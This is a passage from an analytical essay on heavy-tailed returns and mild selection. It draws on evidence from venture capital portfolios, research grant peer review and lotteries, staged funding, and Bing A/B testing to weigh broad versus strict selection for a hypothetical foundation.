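The last figure follows from the two Norwegian thresholds of three and fifty times the stake. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the mean is infinite at 1 or below. Reaction Wheel gives a simple model of how an index near 1 could arise. Suppose a company's value grows at a constant rate g and the investor sells after an exponentially distributed time that averages i years. The value exceeds x only if the sale comes later than log(x)/g, which has probability x^(-1/(g·i)). With growth of 26% a year and an average wait of four years, the tail index 1/(g·i) is 0.96. The post suggests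 that competition keeps the index near 1, since heavier tails would attract more money until the opportunities ran out.

But the tail may not have a single index. In the Correlation Ventures data, 35% of financings returned at least the stake and 10% returned at least five times the stake, which implies an index of 0.8 over that range. Only 4% returned at least ten times the stake, which implies an index of 1.3 between five and ten times. A lognormal distribution steepens in this way, and Cochrane (2004) found in *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* that a lognormal describes venture returns well. Othman rejects the lognormal because it falls below the AngelList data from about ten times the stake and makes the best return, of over 100 times, virtually impossible. That evidence comes from very few companies. Only 1% of the profitable investments, or at most 18, returned 22 times the stake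 or more.

Whether returns are lognormal or Pareto matters little for moderate selection. Cochrane estimates that annual log returns have a standard deviation of 89%. If each year's return is independent, the five-year returns are lognormal, with the top 1% of investments holding about 37% of the value, compared with 35% under a Pareto with an index of 1.3. But the top millionth holds 0.3% of the value under the lognormal and 4% under the Pareto. Arguments that depend on an infinite mean therefore depend on the far tail, where there are hardly any data.

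The data also have a bias towards success. Cochrane explains that a company's value can be observed only when it goes public, finds a buyer or raises new money, all of which are more likely when it has done well. Correcting for this reduced the mean log return from 108% to 15% and the ordinary mean return from 698% to 59%. These drops are partly due to a change of units, because the uncorrected figures cover the whole period until the company went public or was sold, while the corrected ones cover one year. Even so, the bias is large, and it affects Othman's sample, which includes only investments that had ended or changed in value. Many of those values were also estimates, because AngelList usually priced an unsold stake at the company's latest funding round, without an audit.

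Newer databases have similar problems. AngelList's *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* (December 2025) criticizes the data provider PitchBook for adding a company's earliest funding round only once the company becomes visible, which leaves out many unremarkable rounds. *Beyond Picking Winners* (Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of about 9% in its own data, compared with about 2% among all early-stage deals. The Norwegian figures have a different weakness, because Karlsen and colleagues cap the highest 0.5% of returns in their summary table, and those returns matter most when the tail is heavy.

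### Why buying everything beats most portfolios

Othman drew 50,000 random portfolios of ten companies from the 1,808 and compared each with an equal investment in all 1,808. Buying everything beat 66% of the portfolios. Othman then charged the portfolio managers 10% of the capital and 20% of overall profits, and charged the buyer of everything 20% of the profit on each successful deal. After these fees, buying everything beat 74%. When Othman replaced the actual profits with random draws from the fitted power law, buying everything beat 73% before fees and 78% after, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the AngelList deals.

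Before fees, the portfolios earned the same on average as buying every company, because they were random samples of the same companies. Suppose one company in 100 returns 100 times the stake and the rest return nothing. An investor who puts equal amounts into all of them gets their money back. About 90% of ten-company portfolios miss the winner and lose everything, while the other 10% return roughly ten times the money invested. Buying every company therefore beats about nine in ten of these portfolios, even though its return equals their average.

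Buying more companies therefore makes the result more reliable, but slowly. With a tail index of 1.3, halving the typical gap between a portfolio's return and the true average takes about 20 times as many companies, compared with four times as many when returns are thin-tailed.

An earlier paper by Othman, *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019), went further. It modeled seed investments, the first outside money that a start-up raises, and concluded that returns on the winning ones follow a power law with no finite mean. With such returns, missing the best investment could cause "theoretically infinite" regret, and anyone who picks imperfectly will eventually do worse than someone who buys every credible deal. *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (Kauffman Fellows, 2019) reports that in simulations of ten-year periods, buying broadly beat 90–95% of investors, even when they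 had some skill.

In that interview, Othman says that making more investments raises the expected return. With no finite mean, the expected return is infinite even for one investment, so making more investments raises the typical return instead. At a tail index of 0.8, holding ten times as many companies multiplies the typical average return by about 1.8. If there is any upper limit on how much a company can be worth, the expected return is finite and does not depend on the number of holdings.

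A broader fund's return also tends to be closer to the average, even when the average is disappointing. Farina and colleagues simulated funds with a tail index of 1.05 and found that almost none with over 200 companies lost money. But when they capped each return at 50 times the stake, the chance of doubling the fund's money rose with fund size up to about 40 companies, then fell. Under that cap the average investment returns about 1.7 times the stake, so a broad enough fund will almost certainly fail to double its money. They also report that larger funds lose money more often at a tail index of 1.3. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which gives an average return of about 1.3 times the stake and implies that losses should become rarer as funds grow.

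Real portfolios seem to support Othman. *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) examined 10,665 investors on AngelList. Almost 90% of those with stakes in at least 90 companies had made money, at least on paper, compared with fewer than half of those with stakes in three or fewer. The average annual return was nearly seven percentage points higher with 100 companies than with one. Koh and Othman regard this rise in the average as evidence for an infinite mean, though they acknowledge that better investors may hold more companies.

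A third explanation requires neither skill nor an infinite mean. Uneven results across investors lower their average annual return, even when their total gain is the same. Suppose two investors put in equal amounts, and over four years one loses everything while the other quadruples their money. Their annual returns are −100% and 41%, an average of about −29%. If they had shared the two investments equally, both would have doubled their money and earned 19% a year.

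AngelList also benefits when investors buy broadly. It manages a fund that spreads money across start-ups, and Koh and Othman present that fund favourably. AngelList has asked American regulators to open such investing to the general public. SyndicateRoom has a similar interest. Dixon and Evans, however, wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that makes money by picking start-ups.

### How much skill picking requires

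The investor Peter Thiel advises holding only seven or eight companies, each of which seems able to return ten times the investment. He argues, in a passage Reaction Wheel quotes, that few businesses deserve that much confidence, so anyone who buys a hundred is probably thinking carelessly. Dave McClure, another investor, replies that only 1–2% of investments are in companies that become worth a billion dollars, so a fund needs at least 50 to 100 holdings for a reasonable chance of owning one.

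Othman's simulation doesn't test Thiel's advice, because its managers pick at random. If 1.5% of companies become billion-dollar companies, a random portfolio of 100 has a 78% chance of containing at least one, and a random portfolio of eight has an 11% chance. To reach 78% with eight companies, Thiel's investor would have to pick companies that each have a 17% chance of becoming worth a billion dollars, more than 11 times the average.

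Investors do differ, but evidence of an advantage that large is lacking. Karlsen and colleagues attribute about 41% of the variation in Norwegian returns, on a logarithmic scale, to lasting differences between investors. Some of this may be luck, since only around a tenth of the investors made more than one investment. A more direct comparison divides investors into thirds by the quality predicted from their wealth, experience and connections. The best third were 1.2 percentage points more likely to land in the top 5% of outcomes, but only 0.2 points more likely to achieve moderate returns. Their advantage was concentrated in the top outcomes, where heavy tails make it most valuable, but it raised the chance of such an outcome by only about a quarter.

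*Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) finds that 5% of American venture capitalists made about 90% of the profits, and that only 38% of those who had ever invested had even one success. Luck alone would produce much of this concentration. If everyone made one random investment from a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.3, the luckiest 5% would receive half of all proceeds. Past success also predicts future success, which is better evidence of skill than this concentration. Five earlier successes are associated with a success rate that is higher by 47% of the average rate.

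Some of that advantage comes from being offered better companies. Jackson and Strebulaev compared people who narrowly made the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's annual ranking of 100 venture capitalists, with people who narrowly missed it. Over the next few years, those on the list were about 10% more likely to succeed, because of new investments rather than ones they already held. A magazine ranking doesn't make anyone a better judge of start-ups, so the most likely explanation is that good companies became more willing to take their money. This corresponds to giving a mild optimizer a better base distribution rather than a better score.

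An investor who is modestly better than chance at picking companies can have a higher expected return than someone who buys everything, yet still do worse most of the time. In the example with one winner in 100, suppose a skilled investor picks winners 50% more often than chance. The investor's ten-company portfolios return 1.5 times the money invested on average, while buying everything only returns the money invested. But 86% of those portfolios contain no winner and lose everything. So Othman's finding that broad buying beats nearly all skilled investors is compatible with skilled investors having higher expected returns.

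Buying broadly also requires some selection. Othman recommends buying every *credible* deal, but admits that "credible" is hard to define when a start-up may be two people with a slide deck. One possible test is whether some attainable version of the company could raise another round of funding. This satisficer's threshold could exclude the best investments if Evans is right that transformative ideas look bad at first. In September 2026, Othman published an article titled *The Impossibility of “Indexing” Seed*.

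### Many mild draws

Buying every credible deal is similar to running a quantilizer many times with q close to 1. The score hardly influences the choice, and the chance of a big success comes from making many draws. This is practical in venture capital because one financing in 25 returns ten times the stake, so 50 random picks have an 87% chance of including at least one such success. The foundation's great discoveries are far rarer, at five in 10,000, so 20 random grants would have only a 1% chance of funding one.

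Mild selection works much better when it is repeated. If the foundation's score is accurate enough to put all five discoveries in the top hundred, twenty random picks from that hundred have a 68% chance of including at least one, compared with 5% for a single pick. Funding all hundred would include all five, even if the score couldn't distinguish a great discovery from a good project.

However, hidden harm adds up across grants. Twenty picks from the top 1% have a worst-case expected harm of 2,000c, where c is the average hidden harm per project. If all ten harmful proposals in the earlier example reached the top hundred, twenty grants would include two of them on average. The chance of including at least one would be 90%, higher than the chance of funding a discovery.

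Whether to buy broadly or select more strictly depends on whether harm or money is the tighter constraint. A hundred random projects have an expected harm of 100c, which is also the worst-case expected harm of one pick from the top 1%. With an accurate score and a tail index of 1.3, the hundred projects are worth about 430 in total and the single pick about 150. So a foundation with plenty of money and a fixed tolerance for harm gets nearly three times as much value by buying broadly, but it has to pay for a hundred projects that are worth only 4.3 each on average.

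Heavier tails reduce this advantage of breadth. At a tail index of 3, a hundred random projects are worth over 20 times as much as one pick from the top 1%, because the best projects are not much better than the rest. At an index of 1.1, they are worth only about one and a half times as much. Heavy tails favour breadth when a foundation can't identify the winners from the score, or wants to be fairly sure of funding at least one. They don't by themselves make weak selection better than accurate selection.

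The calculation for random picks also assumes that projects succeed or fail independently. Liang and colleagues modelled 9,255 venture deals that could succeed or fail together because they had similar founders, locations or markets. These links left the expected number of successes unchanged but made very high numbers more likely and modest numbers less likely. A foundation whose proposals all come from one AI model may have the same problem, because a flaw in the model could lead a hundred proposals to miss the same discovery or cause harm at the same time.

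### Losses beyond the stake

A venture investor can lose only the money invested. A portfolio of a hundred $10,000 investments can lose at most $1 million, while one success can return many times that. When losses are limited and gains are unlimited, Carey's analysis favours either maximizing or imitating, which correspond roughly to Thiel's concentrated bets and Othman's broad buying.

Losses from hidden harm have no such floor. Suppose projects return twice their cost on average, as in the Norwegian data, but one in 1,000 also does damage worth 1,000 times its cost. The expected damage per project then equals its cost, cancelling the expected profit. A larger portfolio is more likely to contain a great success, but it is also more likely to contain a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1% with ten such projects and 63% with 1,000.

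Venture returns do not include any harm that companies do to people other than their investors. The data therefore show how breadth affects the investor's profit, but they are little evidence of how it affects everyone else. If a single disaster would outweigh any number of successes, a foundation should fund fewer projects, even if each one is profitable on average.

A foundation can come closer to the investor's position by limiting the possible damage before funding broadly. For instance, it could pay for a small, contained trial of each project and expand only those that prove safe. This works for a drug whose side effects appear in the trial, but not for a project whose harm appears only at full scale.

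## Research funding and the search for rare breakthroughs

Public research agencies regularly face the foundation's problem. They receive many more proposals than they can fund, and experts must score them long before anyone knows their worth. Much of the benefit of a successful project goes to people outside the agency, so the agency can't judge its choices afterwards by financial returns, as a venture fund can.

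### How concentrated the returns are

*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) reports that the top 10% of innovations captured between 48% and 93% of total returns, depending on the sample. If returns follow a Pareto distribution, the tail index is about 1.5 for the 48% share and about 1.03 for the 93% share.

Returns on new medicines are almost as unequal. *A New Look at the Returns and Risks to Pharmaceutical R&D* examined 100 drugs introduced in the United States in the 1970s. The average drug earned about the industry's 9% cost of capital, but only the top 30 covered the average cost of research and development. *The distribution of sales revenues from pharmaceutical innovation* (Grabowski and Vernon, 2000) examined 110 drugs introduced between 1988 and 1992, and the top tenth brought in more than half of the group's sales. Both samples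 contain only drugs that reached the market. Most candidates fail in trials and earn nothing, so returns across all the projects companies start must be even more unequal.

Researchers have estimated the value of patents from citations by later patents and from owners' estimates. Silverberg and Verspagen's *The size distribution of innovations revisited* analysed both kinds of data, including owners' estimates from the Netherlands and Britain. As with venture returns, economists disagree about whether the far tail of patent values is lognormal or heavier.

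Citations to scientific papers appear less concentrated at the very top. Among more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the median grant led to papers with 116 citations in total, and the average was 291. A lognormal distribution with that median and average gives about half of all citations to the top 10% of grants and about 17% to the top 1%. Under a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.3, the top 1% would receive 35% of citations.

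None of these measures is close to true value. A drug that takes its sales from an equally good competitor earns a lot but adds little, while a cheap treatment for a disease common in poor countries may earn little but add a lot. A patent's value to its owner leaves out what everyone else gains from the invention. Citations measure attention from other scientists, and a paper that founds a field can have only tens of times as many citations as a competent one. If true value is more concentrated than citations are, studies that count citations understate what a funder loses by missing the best projects.

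### What reviewers can predict

The NIH ranks proposals by percentile, with 0 the best, and mostly funds them in that order until the money runs out. Danielle Li and Leila Agha used NIH data in 2015 to reach a favourable conclusion about peer review. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the data a year later and reached a much less favourable one in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016).

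The earlier analysis covered 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar records, a score ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. The difference was larger for rarer successes, with 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1% and 22% fewer in the most-cited 0.1%. Scores were most informative among the best-ranked proposals. Grants near percentile 0 produced an average of about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near percentile 10, a difference as large as the average number of such papers per grant.

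Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was paired with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations at all.

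Both sets of results can be right, because a score can explain very little of the variation and still be useful. Fang and colleagues found that each one-point improvement in percentile was associated with 9.6 more citations, so grants at percentile 0 would average about 190 more than grants at percentile 20, a large difference when the overall average is around 300. The score explains little of the variation because individual grants differ by far more, with a standard deviation of about 600. Fang and colleagues' 54% figure also concerns which grants finish above the median, whereas a funder looking for breakthroughs cares about the top 1% or less.

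But a doubled chance of a rare success is still small. An average of 0.05 top papers per grant means that at most one grant in 20 produced such a paper, so most grants with excellent scores produced none. The data also include only proposals that the NIH funded, so they can't show how many breakthroughs it turned away.

### The penalty for novelty

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether reviewers mark down unusual ideas. They ran a real grant competition at an American medical school, in which 142 reviewers each scored 15 proposals, assigned at random from a set of 150. The reviewers, who were themselves researchers, did not know who had written them. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

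After controlling for topic, the applicant's record and features of the proposal, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale, about one standard deviation. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this drop, and at low levels of novelty, scores rose with a little more novelty. Without the controls, the drop was only 0.25 points, which chance could explain. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reviewers misunderstanding unfamiliar ideas, but they can't rule out that highly novel proposals are worth less on average.

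The evidence that specialists score more harshly is stronger, because reviewers were assigned at random. Reviewers scored the proposals closest to their own expertise about one point lower than the most distant ones. If only the closest experts had scored each proposal, its rank among the 150 would have changed by more than 30 places on average. An applicant's chance of funding therefore depends a good deal on which reviewers read the proposal.

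How much the novelty penalty harms a funder's results depends on what novel research produces. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations over 14 years to about 1.06 million papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as highly novel if its combinations of cited journals put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty. Compared with similar papers that had no new combinations, these papers had 15% more spread in their citations and 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1%.

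A 40% increase on a chance of about 1% gives about 1.4%. Highly novel papers are only about 1% of the total, so they account for about 1.4% of the hits. A funder who supported only highly novel work would miss nearly all the hits. Novelty is therefore another imperfect proxy, and maximizing it would be no better than maximizing the reviewers' scores. The figures also probably overstate how often novel work succeeds, because they leave out projects that failed so completely that nobody published anything.

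### Panels and lotteries as mild optimizers

A panel that averages its members' scores favours proposals that nobody objects to. If three reviewers give one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5 and another 5, 5 and 1, the first wins, even if the second is the only one any reviewer considers exceptional. A panel that funds only such consensus choices behaves like a mild optimizer. It stays close to what the field already does, so it is less likely to fund either an absurd project or an extraordinary one.

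Unlike a quantilizer, the panel disfavors particular kinds of proposal. A panel biased against novelty removes strange proposals from the pool, so it can fund fewer of them than a random draw from all applications would.

Some reformers have proposed something very close to a quantilizer. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of proposals and the agency then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. *Research Funding* argues for such a modified lottery, citing the same evidence that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

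Suppose an agency can fund 10% of its applications, and it picks them at random from the top 20% instead of funding the top 10%. If scores were perfect and the tail index were 1.3, this doubling of q would lose 41% of the expected value. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, the actual loss would be only about 14% of citations, because the scores contain little information about how much the funded work will be cited.

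The loss of top papers could be larger, because NIH scores are most informative among the best proposals. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the others, while grants with neighbouring scores from 3 to 20 were hard to tell apart. A compromise would be to fund about the top 2% outright and hold a lottery for the rest.

In return for this loss, a lottery saves the time reviewers now spend separating nearly equal proposals and reduces the influence of their shared prejudices. It cannot fund novel proposals that reviewers have already excluded from the top 20%, so a funder that wants those must make the first cut lenient. There is little direct evidence on which system finds more breakthroughs. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) say that evidence for or against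 any method is scant because agencies are reluctant to experiment with their own procedures.

### Letting one person overrule the panel

Goldstein and Kearney studied the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy. ARPA-E collects expert reviews of every full proposal but leaves the choice largely to a program director. Directors are technical specialists on three-year terms, so they have little reason to build a safe record. In data from 2009 to 2015, about half of the funded projects would not have been selected on review scores alone. Directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers called "creative" and proposals on which reviewers disagreed, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

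On short-term measures, projects that directors had rescued from low scores did as well on average as the others. The scores may still contain real information, because the two groups can perform equally well if directors accept a badly scored proposal only when they have another strong reason to fund it. Short-term results also reveal little about rare breakthroughs in energy, which may take decades, and Kearney invests for a venture firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. However, the NIH data show a similar pattern. About 1% of grants were funded despite scores worse than 50, and these did better than their scores implied.

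A rule that requires only one enthusiast lets in any proposal that fools one reviewer. Earlier calculations showed that taking the lower of two independent scores removes nearly all false winners, but they assumed that both scorers would recognize a great project. Suppose instead that three reviewers judge independently, and each has a one in three chance of recognizing any of the foundation's five great discoveries and a 1% chance of mistaking an ordinary project for one. The batch again contains 10,000 proposals.

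| Reviewers who must be enthusiastic | Discoveries accepted, on average | Ordinary projects accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| At least two | 1.3 | 3 |
| At least one | 3.5 | 297 |

Requiring unanimity leaves the foundation with nothing to fund about four times in five. If it has money for one project, it should require two enthusiasts, since a random pick from the projects that qualify is a discovery about 30% of the time. Requiring only one enthusiast captures most of the discoveries but leaves them mixed in a pool of 300 projects, so it makes sense only if the foundation can examine all 300 cheaply.

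Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the rest, so a funder who wants novel ideas can't rely on disagreement to find them.

### Cheap tests before large commitments

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argued for staged funding of start-ups in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014). Nobody can tell in advance which companies will succeed, so investors fund a small experiment first and keep the option to stop. A project that would be a poor investment at full price can be a good one if a cheap test reveals most of what the investor needs to know. As in Weitzman's search rule, being able to discard bad results makes long shots more attractive.

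Suppose a full project costs the foundation $1 million and a pilot costs $50,000. A pilot gives a promising result for 90% of discoveries and 5% of ordinary projects. Running pilots on all 300 projects with at least one enthusiast costs $15 million, and about 18 then receive full funding. The foundation spends about $33 million in total and funds roughly three discoveries. If it spent the same money on 33 full projects picked at random from the 300, it would fund 0.4 discoveries on average.

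The benefit of staging depends on whether discoveries look promising early. If only 10% of them pass the pilot, staging does no better than picking at random. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first three years, and more likely from the fourth year onwards. A funder who renewed grants based on early citations would tend to stop highly novel projects just before their advantage appeared. A better basis for renewal is something the project itself can establish quickly, such as whether a new battery material survives a hundred charges.

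ARPA-E commits to projects in stages, changing them while they run. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that its staff often altered budgets and especially timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that the staff shortened or shrank produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. The staff may have correctly identified the weak projects, but the cuts themselves could also have disrupted the work.

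Responding mainly to failure is the wrong emphasis when value is heavy-tailed. Stopping a bad $1 million project saves at most $1 million, while failing to expand a project that has begun to look like a great discovery can lose hundreds of times as much. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues consider the ARPA approach suited to research with a definite mission and to young technologies in fields where the existing system of innovation works badly. The approach is less obviously suited to basic science, where a program director may not be able to define a useful milestone.

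### Tolerating failure

Researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing what happens to people who fail. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) shows that the best way to encourage innovation is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to reward long-term success. A two-year example shows why. A researcher can use a standard method, which succeeds half the time each year, or try a new one. The new method has a 20% chance of being sound, in which case it succeeds every year. Each success is worth 10 with the new method and 1 with the standard method.

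The funder wants the researcher to try the new method in the first year and go back to the standard one if it fails. The expected value of this plan is 4.4, compared with 1 for the standard method in both years. But the expected number of successes is only 0.8, compared with 1, so a researcher whose pay depends on the number of successes will choose the standard method. If the funder pays only for success in the second year, the researcher will prefer the new method too. It gives a 60% chance of a second-year success, compared with 50% for the standard method, because the researcher has learned by then which method to use.

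A threat to end support after a first-year failure reverses this. The researcher then succeeds in the second year 20% of the time by starting with the new method and 25% of the time by starting with the standard one. People in a laboratory experiment behaved similarly. They explored more when they were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success than they did under ordinary performance pay, and the threat of termination could reduce exploration.

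This is a problem for staged funding, which works by ending projects. The blog Nintil discusses a model in which a funder maximizes breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. It objects that the model treats the pool of projects as fixed. Scientists who expect to lose their funding quickly may never propose the slow, uncertain projects that the funder wants. One remedy is to stop the project but keep supporting the scientist.

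The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American private funder, comes close to doing this. It supports selected biologists for years at a time and lets them change direction. It renews more than 80% of them and gives the rest two years of reduced support. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and worked mostly under NIH grants. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also had 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the least-cited of their earlier work.

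Azoulay and colleagues take more hits and more flops together as a sign of riskier research. But the number of flops rose by a slightly smaller percentage than the total number of papers, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became hits rose by about 40%. This pattern might reflect better research as well as riskier research.

The result could also reflect HHMI choosing better scientists. Nintil points out that the HHMI investigators already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group before their appointment, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. Career totals include the earlier papers, so these raw figures understate any change, but an effect near 96% depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Nintil also disputes the description of NIH grants as typically lasting three years, since fewer than 10% of the standard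 ones are that short.

Nintil also compares the most successful scientist in each group, but this argument is weaker. The most successful HHMI investigator had 144 papers in the top 1%, while the most successful scientist in the comparison group had 38, even though that group was over five times as large. When success is heavy-tailed, one person can be far ahead of everyone else. If the two groups had been equally good, that person would still have been an HHMI investigator about 16% of the time.

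The HHMI results make tolerance of failure look promising for scientists who have already shown unusual ability. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the NIH treated everyone this way, because HHMI chooses a small elite and gives each of them a lot of money.

### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to charity in *Hits-based giving* (2016), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argued that a philanthropist should be willing to support projects that are more than 90% likely to fail if the possible success is large enough. The essay's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. A donor who insisted on strong evidence or expert agreement might have refused both.

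Critics reply that this excuses weak evidence, because famous successes are easy to collect afterwards and a funder who expects most grants to fail can explain away each failure. Probability partly supports this objection. If each grant has a 1% chance of a great success, 50 grants in a row will all fail 61% of the time, and it takes about 300 straight failures to cast doubt on the 1% estimate at the usual 5% level. A funder making ten large grants a year could therefore be wrong about its chances for 30 years without the results showing it. Scherer and Harhoff likewise conclude that a technology programme needs many projects to have a good chance of a notable success, and that even with a large portfolio much of the outcome depends on luck.

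A further problem is that the funder's guesses about the size of a possible success can be wrong by factors of a thousand, so the optimizer's curse may be severe. Karnofsky's argument justifies funding unlikely projects, but it doesn't justify trusting the largest estimates of their payoff.

Staged grants partly answer the critics because they produce evidence sooner. A funder can predict how many pilots will pass, and comparing a predicted pass rate of 6% with the results of 300 pilots tests its judgement long before any breakthrough. So the research on funding supports choosing a varied set of projects, with small first commitments and some protection for people whose ideas fail, more strongly than it supports choosing only the projects reviewers rank highest. This research assumes that a failed project only wastes its budget. Where failure could injure people, the limits on hidden harm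 still apply, and the funder has less experience from which to estimate that harm when a project is unfamiliar.

### When citations become the target

Nearly all the scientific evidence above relies on citation counts, which some researchers inflate by citing their own papers heavily or agreeing with colleagues to cite each other. Some journal editors press authors to cite the editors' own journals, which raises the impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. The company that publishes impact factors has repeatedly removed journals from its rankings for suspicious citation patterns of this kind.

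Citation counts can also rise without any dishonesty. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, which does not show that the average paper became twice as valuable. Comparing papers only with others of the same age and field corrects for that growth, but not for citations traded between friends.

If the foundation trained its scoring model on citations, these errors would affect which projects it chose. The model could learn to give higher scores to fashionable topics and to authors whom many colleagues cite out of habit. If citations were counted two or three years after publication, it would also learn to give lower scores to highly novel work. Wang and colleagues recommend using several indicators and longer periods, which makes the score harder to exploit but means waiting more than a decade for some of the data.

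## What thousands of product experiments show about screening ideas

A company that runs a website can find out within weeks how a change affects its users' behaviour, whereas a research funder may wait ten years to learn whether a project mattered. The company compares a random group of users who see the new version with another group who see the old one. Large internet companies run thousands of these A/B tests a year. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) used records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to work out how such a company should screen its ideas.

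### Many small tests or a few large ones

In the model, a firm has many untested ideas and a limited number of users to test them on. Each idea has an unknown true value V. A test on n users estimates V with a normally distributed error. The standard error, which is the typical size of that error, is proportional to 1/√n, so a test with a quarter of the users has twice the standard error. After the tests, the firm combines each result with what it knows about ideas in general and launches every idea whose expected value is above zero. It can launch any number of ideas, and their values add up.

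How the firm should divide its users among ideas depends on whether the average of V³, called the third moment, is finite. For a power-law tail, this requires a tail index above 3. In that case, if users are scarce, the firm should test only some of its ideas and divide all its users among them. If the index is below 3, it should test every idea, however small the tests become.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, a preliminary draft of the paper, give a rough argument for why the dividing line is 3. Suppose the firm launches only ideas whose results are at least five standard errors above zero. Luck alone almost never produces such a result, and nearly every idea with a true value above seven standard errors will pass. Call that level t. The fraction of ideas above t is proportional to t^(-a), where a is the tail index, and their average value is proportional to t. Since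 t is itself proportional to 1/√n,

value found per idea ∝ n^((a − 1)/2)

If the firm halves the size of its tests, it can test twice as many ideas with the same users:

| Tail index of idea value | Value found per idea after halving the tests | Total value from twice as many ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 90% | 180% |
| 2 | 71% | 141% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 35% | 71% |

At an index of 1.3, half-size tests lose little value because even a crude test reveals an enormous success, and they miss only the smaller ones. At an index of 4, the smaller successes account for most of the value. The typical idea is also slightly harmful in this model, so a weak positive result isn't enough reason for the firm to adopt an idea, and a very small test is nearly useless.

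Testing many ideas can be worthwhile even when their quality is normally distributed rather than heavy-tailed. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derived an exact formula for the value of a test in the normal case. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, applied this model at Netflix. In the model, each test has an efficient size, and a firm with enough users to test every idea at that size should do so. For a Netflix programme with 250 million users, the best plan would run several orders of magnitude more tests than the company does, assuming that tests cost nothing and the extra ideas are as good as the current ones.

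Sudijono and colleagues found that far fewer tests are best if the firm can launch only one idea, as when a foundation can fund only one project. Broad testing can still be better when tails are heavy. Spreading the same users over four times as many ideas doubles the standard error. At a tail index of 1.3, the value of the best idea also rises by a factor of about 2.9, so that idea is easier to identify. At an index of 3, the value rises by a factor of only 1.6, so the best idea is harder to identify. With a single winner, broad testing therefore stops being better at a tail index of roughly 2 instead of 3.

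### The Bing experiments

The Bing data covered about 1,500 experiments, with an average of nearly 20 million users each. The main metric was the success rate, the share of a user's searches in which they found what they were looking for. Most changes hardly affected it. The middle half of the results spanned only 0.036 percentage points, while the best result was a gain of 1.5%. Practitioners valued a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

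Azevedo and colleagues fitted a Student's t distribution to the true effects, allowing for the known standard error of each test. Their 2018 draft put the tail index for success rate at 1.15. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used a later estimate of 1.31, almost the same as the working value in the calculations above. Both estimates are far below 3, and even below 2, the level under which the variance is infinite. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the power law can't hold for arbitrarily large effects, but it describes the range that Bing's engineers encounter.

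The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to a later version of the paper quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter. Under a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.3, the top 2% would produce only about 40%. Bing's share is higher partly because many ideas there did nothing or made the product worse.

According to the same version, testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would raise productivity by 17.05%, if the extra ideas were as good as the others. The rough formula above gives 16.7%. Testing the extra ideas would be profitable even if each extra experiment cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

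Bing could find some of these extra ideas among those it already rejects. In one area of the search engine, about 20% of the changes that engineers developed never reached an A/B test because they failed an earlier screening, in which people judged their quality. A preliminary analysis in the 2018 draft suggested that these judgements predicted test results poorly, so the rejected ideas were probably about as good as the rest. The screening left more users for other tests, but it also removed ideas that might have been rare successes. As with staged research funding, a lenient first screening is worthwhile when the next test is informative and needs few resources.

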